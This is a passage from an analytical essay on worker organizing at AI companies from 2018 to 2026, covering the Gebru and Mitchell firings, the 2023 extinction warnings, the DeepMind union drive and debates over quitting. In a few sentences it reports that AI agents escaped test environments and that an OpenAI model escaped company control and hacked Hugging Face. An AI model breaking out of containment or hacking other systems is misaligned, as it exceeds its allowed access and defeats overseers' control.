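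The new union soon had a chance to act as that counterforce, when Google investigated Mitchell. It condemned the investigation, according to Fox Business' *New Google union condemns investigation of AI ethics researcher*, but Google fired her a month later. Fewer than one in 500 employees belonged to the union and nobody stopped work, so its failure is weak evidence about unions with more power. A majority union with a contract might have required Google to show good cause before an independent arbitrator. Even that might not have helped Gebru and Mitchell, because they were managers and American labor law generally doesn't protect supervisors who organize. Gebru called for "much stronger labor protection laws" so that AI researchers could organize, MIT Sloan reported.

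Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, to do critical research without funding from technology companies. Hanna and Baker left Google to join her there in early 2022.

Whittaker, by then AI Now's faculty director, thought Google had told anyone who wanted to do such research, "We're not going to tolerate it." She expected a sharper split between research inside companies and at places like AI Now. In another comment, which the AI Now Institute republished, she said, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue."

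Ethics researchers inside Google did sometimes change its products. Gebru and Mitchell's team had helped persuade the company to offer a face-recognition service that identified only public figures, and only for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold much broader services. The team also got Google to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies. But Google could fire its internal critics whenever it liked, and did so when they criticized a technology it was counting on. Outside researchers are harder to silence, but they have less money and computing power, and they seldom see what a company is building. They therefore depend on insiders, as AI Now had argued in 2018.

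### The extinction warnings of 2023

In late March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to pause work on their most advanced systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organized the letter. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Mollman (2023) reported that Pichai would not commit Google to a pause. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed.

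The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Its four named authors, including Mitchell, responded within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as labeling AI-generated media, but said that talk of all-powerful future AI distracted from harms that companies were already causing. They wanted regulation requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

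In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said he knew of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and researchers signed it, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

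### Whittaker's objections

Whittaker replied to Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said Hinton had been at Google through the protests and the firings, but she had not seen him at a rally or heard him defend anyone. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that senior figures who stay silent while a company punishes critics are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. Her argument seems right about organizing, and it applies to anyone who hopes insiders will warn the public about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton's warning is true.

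Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. Whittaker found this stunning. She said the people who suffer most from AI now are Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that for them the harm is already existential. Hinton was using the word to refer to the survival of the species, while Whittaker meant that a system can wreck a particular person's life. She was also asking why the danger that might reach wealthy men got so much more attention than the ones that didn't, a reasonable question even if extinction would be far worse.

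She refused to sign either document because she thought they were not in good faith. The signatories, she told another interviewer that year, were "the people who could actually pause it if they wanted to". That is a fair criticism of Altman, and of Musk, who announced an AI company of his own less than four months after calling for a pause. It doesn't apply to the many academics who signed and had no AI lab to stop. Max Tegmark, who organized the pause letter, told The Guardian that many of the executives privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" in which "no company can pause alone". Project Maven partly supports this, since other firms took up the work when Google left. Still, an executive who believes this could at least promise publicly to stop if the others do.

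Whittaker also thought the extinction warnings were convenient for the industry. Acting on Gebru's warnings would mean changing how the companies make money, she said, but if you act on Hinton's, "you sit around a table at Davos and feel scared". Her criticism fits the one-sentence statement, which made no specific demands, but not the pause letter, which called on companies to stop developing their most valuable product.

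Whittaker's last objection concerned Hinton's remark that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. She agreed but doubted that it was more effective, because employees who refuse together can stop the work: "Without people doing it, it doesn't happen." The events of 2020 to 2023 provide little evidence for or against this. Hinton's departure drew enormous publicity but did not slow Google down. Gebru's colleagues signed letters, and a few quit, but they did not stop work together.

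### Two accounts of the danger

Meyer heard Whittaker speak in Berlin in June 2023 and, in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (2023), described her position and the extinction warnings as rival extremes. They have more in common than that suggests, since Whittaker and those warning of extinction both blame commercial competition and distrust companies' promises to regulate themselves, though they draw different conclusions from this.

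| | Labor-justice framing | Existential risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Biased, invasive or exploitative systems now, and lasting power for a few companies | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Who is at fault | Companies that put revenue first and punish critics | Developers racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control |
| What workers should demand | A say over projects, the right to refuse, protection from retaliation | A slowdown until developers can show that systems are safe |
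| What counts as success | Workers and the people AI affects share in the decisions | Nobody builds a system that humans can't control |

The existential risk column is partly a reconstruction, because the documents of 2023 were addressed to labs and governments and described no role for ordinary employees. The two positions could conflict in the last row. If a company gave its staff half the seats on its board, and the staff voted to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, Whittaker's side would have won much of what it asked for, but the risk that worries Hinton's side would be no lower. A pause agreed among a few chief executives would reduce that risk but give workers no more say.

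In the shorter term the two sets of demands are compatible, and people on the existential risk side said so. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Whittaker worried about attention and political effort, which are limited. She told Context in June 2023 that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk "building power and making demands", and pointed to the Hollywood writers and actors who were then trying to limit AI in their workplaces. Neither side offered much evidence in 2023 on whether extinction warnings take support away from such campaigns.

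The other main reply is that the motives behind a warning don't determine whether it is true. Executives may well have liked a warning that made their products sound powerful, and Hinton may have been late and unsupportive, but a machine that could escape human control would be just as dangerous either way. Whittaker therefore needed a separate argument that no such machine was coming.

When Fast Company asked Whittaker whether AI might come to life and wipe out humanity, she answered that there was no evidence of large models having "the spark of consciousness", that people could still unplug the servers, and that the discussion was about "a thing that is largely kind of made up". But a system doesn't have to be conscious to do damage its developers never intended. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.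 Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are a long way from extinction, but they mean that loss of control, at least on a small scale, is no longer hypothetical. They also count against the picture in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" of a language model as a parrot stitching words together, though the paper's points about biased and undocumented data don't depend on that picture.

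Whittaker can fairly answer that companies built those agents, chose how to test them and decided what to disclose, so the incidents are also about corporate power. Her recent warnings have focused more on the technology's behavior. In public talks in 2025, she argued that AI agents threaten privacy and security because they need access to a person's messages, browser and payment details to work. AI Now has avoided the extinction debate. *Artificial Power*, its 2025 report, treated the promise of human-level AI as a mythology that helps companies put off questions about who pays for the technology and who gains from it.

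## Organizing at AI companies over weapons and over extinction, 2023 to 2026

Google's managers had supported the 2018 walkout, but they responded to the next large protest with firings. On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days, and the organizers later put the total at about 50. The organizers said some of them had only been bystanders, while Google said everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption. In February 2025 the company removed its pledge against weapons work, the most lasting result of the Maven protest, from its AI principles. To explain the change, two of its executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

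Abdalla (2025) argued in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that protest at large technology companies had become less effective since Maven and Dragonfly, because companies retaliate more and now write contracts that worker pressure can't end. Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for employee actions at Google and Microsoft, including individual ones such as quitting. The search returned 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant, and these yielded 153 actions. Anonymous leaks made up 22 percent of the actions, as did petitions and other quiet internal protests. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

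The fall may partly reflect what newspapers chose to cover, as Abdalla acknowledges. The study also counted actions without measuring whether they worked, so the claim about effectiveness is based on comparing well-known cases. Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had protested to compare 37 tactics, four at a time, by risk and impact. Their rankings were consistent, though only five people completed a full set. Abdalla concluded that a "radical flank", a minority using more disruptive tactics, could help the wider movement. The opinions of a few activists are weak evidence for that, and the Nimbus sit-ins suggest that disruption can simply get people fired.

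JS Tan, a coauthor of the 2021 study of AI protests, gave Blanc a broader explanation in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026). According to Tan, higher interest rates from 2022 made companies less willing to spend on pay and perks, and many executives moved to the right in reaction to their own employees' unrest. They then laid off AI ethics teams, content moderators and others, partly to regain control. If Tan is right, the gains of 2018 depended on a hiring market that has since disappeared for most tech workers. The researchers who build the most capable AI models still have that market, and the organizing of 2026 was concentrated among them.

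### The DeepMind union drive

Google's removal of its weapons pledge started a union drive at DeepMind, its AI lab in London, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The drive became public after more than 600 employees from across Google wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026, asking him to refuse any Pentagon contract that would put the company's AI to classified use. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) recounts their argument that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The signatories of the Maven letter had learned about that project from a colleague, but most employees might never learn about classified work.

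On May 1, the Pentagon confirmed a deal that let Google run its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*. Four days later, DeepMind staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. An employer that recognizes a union accepts, voluntarily or under a legal order, that the union bargains for a group of its staff.

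The organizers reported a 98 percent vote in favor, but only CWU members had voted, not DeepMind's employees in general (Fortune, 2026). A company spokesperson said that "there has been no vote to unionize". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many staff want a union.

The DeepMind staff wanted Google to restore the ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. An employee told WIRED, in *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, that the staff would probably also ask for some assurance about layoffs caused by automation. They were considering "research strikes" if Google did nothing.

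On May 20 Google declined to recognize the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but offered talks through Acas, the public mediation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against a union.

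On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the government body that can order an employer to recognize a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Ten days earlier, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Google would admit recruiters from another union, Prospect, because a new British law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

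At the start of December the ballot was still pending. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the union would win if more employees voted yes than no, and that it would then represent 1,200 people. Earlier reports put the group at about 1,000, and WIRED's count covered only "product-focused roles", so the figures may describe different groups. When a union and an employer can't agree on who belongs to the group, the CAC decides. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the CAC scheduled a hearing on the same question for the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff.

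Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher and former organizer, resigned because she believed the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She then published her employment contract, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of her life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff. Whittaker had doubted that leaving was more effective than organizing. Liguori got this response without a union, which is some evidence against Whittaker's view, at least where the demand is easy to grant and the publicity is embarrassing.

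### What a union can bargain over

DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could negotiate about holidays and hours, but not about which contracts or technologies employees work on. They are mostly right about what the law compels. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, a British employer must follow a procedure for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. The two sides can add other subjects, so Google could discuss military work if it chose to.

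A strike over military work would also be legally risky. British law protects unions from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the broadcast of a soccer final to South Africa in protest against apartheid, and the Court of Appeal blocked the union's action. Lord Denning suggested that the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. In a shipping case five years later, another judge warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a protected one just by asking the employer to write its demand into contracts. DeepMind staff would still take less legal risk by demanding a right to refuse projects, which concerns their own duties, than by demanding that Google drop a customer.

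American law requires employers to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to end part of its business, though it did have to bargain over the effects on its workers. A decision to train AI models more slowly looks like the same kind of choice about the direction of the business. A union could propose a slowdown and the company could accept, but the union could not lawfully insist on it to the point of deadlock.

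American employers must bargain over workplace safety, and a union might argue that this includes the risk of AI causing human extinction, since employees would die too. The argument would be novel because the danger doesn't come from conditions in the office. The labor board that would hear it is under Republican leadership and may reconsider several precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. A union would have a much better case for bargaining over the effects of fast development on its members, such as long hours, layoffs or discipline for refusing an assignment.

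### How the extinction camp came to employee letters

In June 2024, a year after the extinction warnings of 2023, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The statement lists risks from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, which covers the fears of both camps. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in The Hill). AI Now had made nearly the same argument in 2018. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

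One critic, in CASMI's *The Open Letter*, was disappointed that people with inside knowledge had written about their contracts instead of the dangers. But the contracts were one reason the public knew so little. Weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and the company then ended the practice. According to a statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

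The next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatories, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Published on July 28, 2026, it asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". About a week earlier, news had broken that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

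The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought this restraint was why so many people signed. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone by default, thought the signatories were still softening the truth. He said that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once.

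*Pacing the Frontier* is weak evidence of worker power because the employees who signed it asked the government for something their chief executives also wanted, which does not put pressure on an employer. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, they made up 9.8 percent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI operations. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on a list captured on the first day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, apparently because they saw some risk in signing publicly (akrolsmir, 2026).

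Employees did push executives later that year. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers openly criticized it. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) traced the dispute through internal messages. Staff also took some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company said its positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources said executives were also adapting to a public backlash. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits.

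### Quit or stay?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Others had left AI labs with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important colleagues still at the company publicly agreed.

The writer Scott Alexander soon argued against making such resignations a rule. *Against SURA* criticizes "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that any company, employee or country that takes the danger seriously must stop at once, whatever its rivals do. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Under Plan C, his name for everything else, the companies that care most about safety stay ahead and use their lead to make their systems safe. If the people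 most worried about extinction have all left by then, those companies will be worse at this safety work, which is the one thing that could still help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted that a pause may fail and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He expected reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance even under Plan C, though he was unsure. He also thought that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect, and that different people can pursue different plans at the same time.

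In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. He argued that Plan C amounts to an ordinary race, justified by the claim that "we are the good guys" and so should build the dangerous machine before the bad guys do. He judges a strategy partly by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and if every lab trusted itself this way, none would slow down. Alexander could reply that the other labs are racing anyway, so a rule that works only if everyone follows it is little use to a lab that follows it alone. The disagreement depends largely on how likely a pause is and whether anyone can make AI safe quickly.

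Whether an individual employee should leave depends largely on who would take the job next. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that the companies can easily fill alignment roles with equally talented people who don't care about extinction. Halberstadt thought it better for people who do care to join, state publicly in advance what would make them leave, and coordinate any resignation with colleagues. A 2025 post, read aloud on *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), had urged worried staff to speak out publicly for a ban on human-level AI. Coxon's resignation shows that leaving and staying can work together, since the endorsement of colleagues still inside gave the warning more weight.

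### How much leverage do AI researchers have?

Top AI researchers have unusual power to press their employers. Companies offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing staff.

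A threat to leave also has to be believable. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares that they forfeit if they quit too early, and those shares are worth more if the company grows quickly. A slowdown may therefore shrink the savings of the employees who demand it. Employees who resign also lose the ability to threaten to withhold their work. A strike avoids that problem, but it needs many people.

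Competition among AI companies helps employees who organize over weapons and hurts those who organize over extinction. A DeepMind researcher who objects to military contracts can move to a company without them, which deprives Google of a scarce worker and satisfies the researcher's conscience. A researcher who fears extinction gains nothing by moving, since the work continues elsewhere. Staff who forced one company to slow down would face the problem Tegmark raised in 2023, that no company can pause alone. By July 2026 leading figures at the companies were saying the same, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees could get around this problem only by acting at several companies at once, or by getting governments to act, which is what the July signatories asked for.

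Worried employees are unevenly spread across AI companies, which makes joint action harder. Almost half of the July signatories worked at Anthropic. Commenters in *Unions for AI safety?* had warned that if safety-minded people gather at one company, fewer remain to organize workers at the others, and that recruiters may stop hiring safety-minded people if they come to associate them with delay. A commenter in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubted that workers would care more about safety than managers do.

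The clearest display of leverage so far lends some support to that doubt. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. The employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt without him. The board had also explained itself badly, and many signatories sincerely thought it was wrecking the company. Still, OpenAI had given its board the power to put safety ahead of profit, and the staff used their leverage to overrule it on behalf of a chief executive.

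Any leverage researchers have may not last. The newsletter Obsolete argued in May 2026 that they are irreplaceable for now but are working to automate their own jobs, so they will lose their power before anyone else does. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan and the organizer Clarissa Redwine discussed how AI had already weakened tech workers in general. DeepMind's organizers gave the same reason for unionizing now. The July signatories wanted the power to slow the automation of AI research, so on this point workers who want job security and workers who fear extinction have the same goal.

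### Shared demands and conflicts

The two camps agree most about protecting employees' speech. Whistleblower protections and a ban on non-disparagement agreements protect both an employee who criticizes a military contract and one who thinks the next model is dangerous. A right to refuse projects, which AI Now requested in 2018, could serve both camps if it covered any serious ethical objection. Their organizations have also begun to cooperate. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, joined unions and labor groups in asking Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

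AI Now wanted workers to know what they are building and who will use it, while people who fear extinction want some information kept secret because a stolen model or leaked method could help a more reckless developer. OpenAI justified its October dismissals by saying that keeping its systems safe requires trust. A company could give that reason honestly or as an excuse to remove critics.

The role of executives is another source of conflict. The July signatories welcomed their chief executives' signatures, but in the labor-justice framing, executives' unchecked power is the problem. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice wants working groups of non-managers to have a real say in whether and how their departments use AI.

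Military use could divide the camps as well. A government with the power to pace AI development could slow the companies while keeping their best models for its own armed forces, which is nearly the opposite of what DeepMind's organizers want. One of them told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about extinction than about contracts with war departments, and that the worry about extinction might be enough to start a union movement there.
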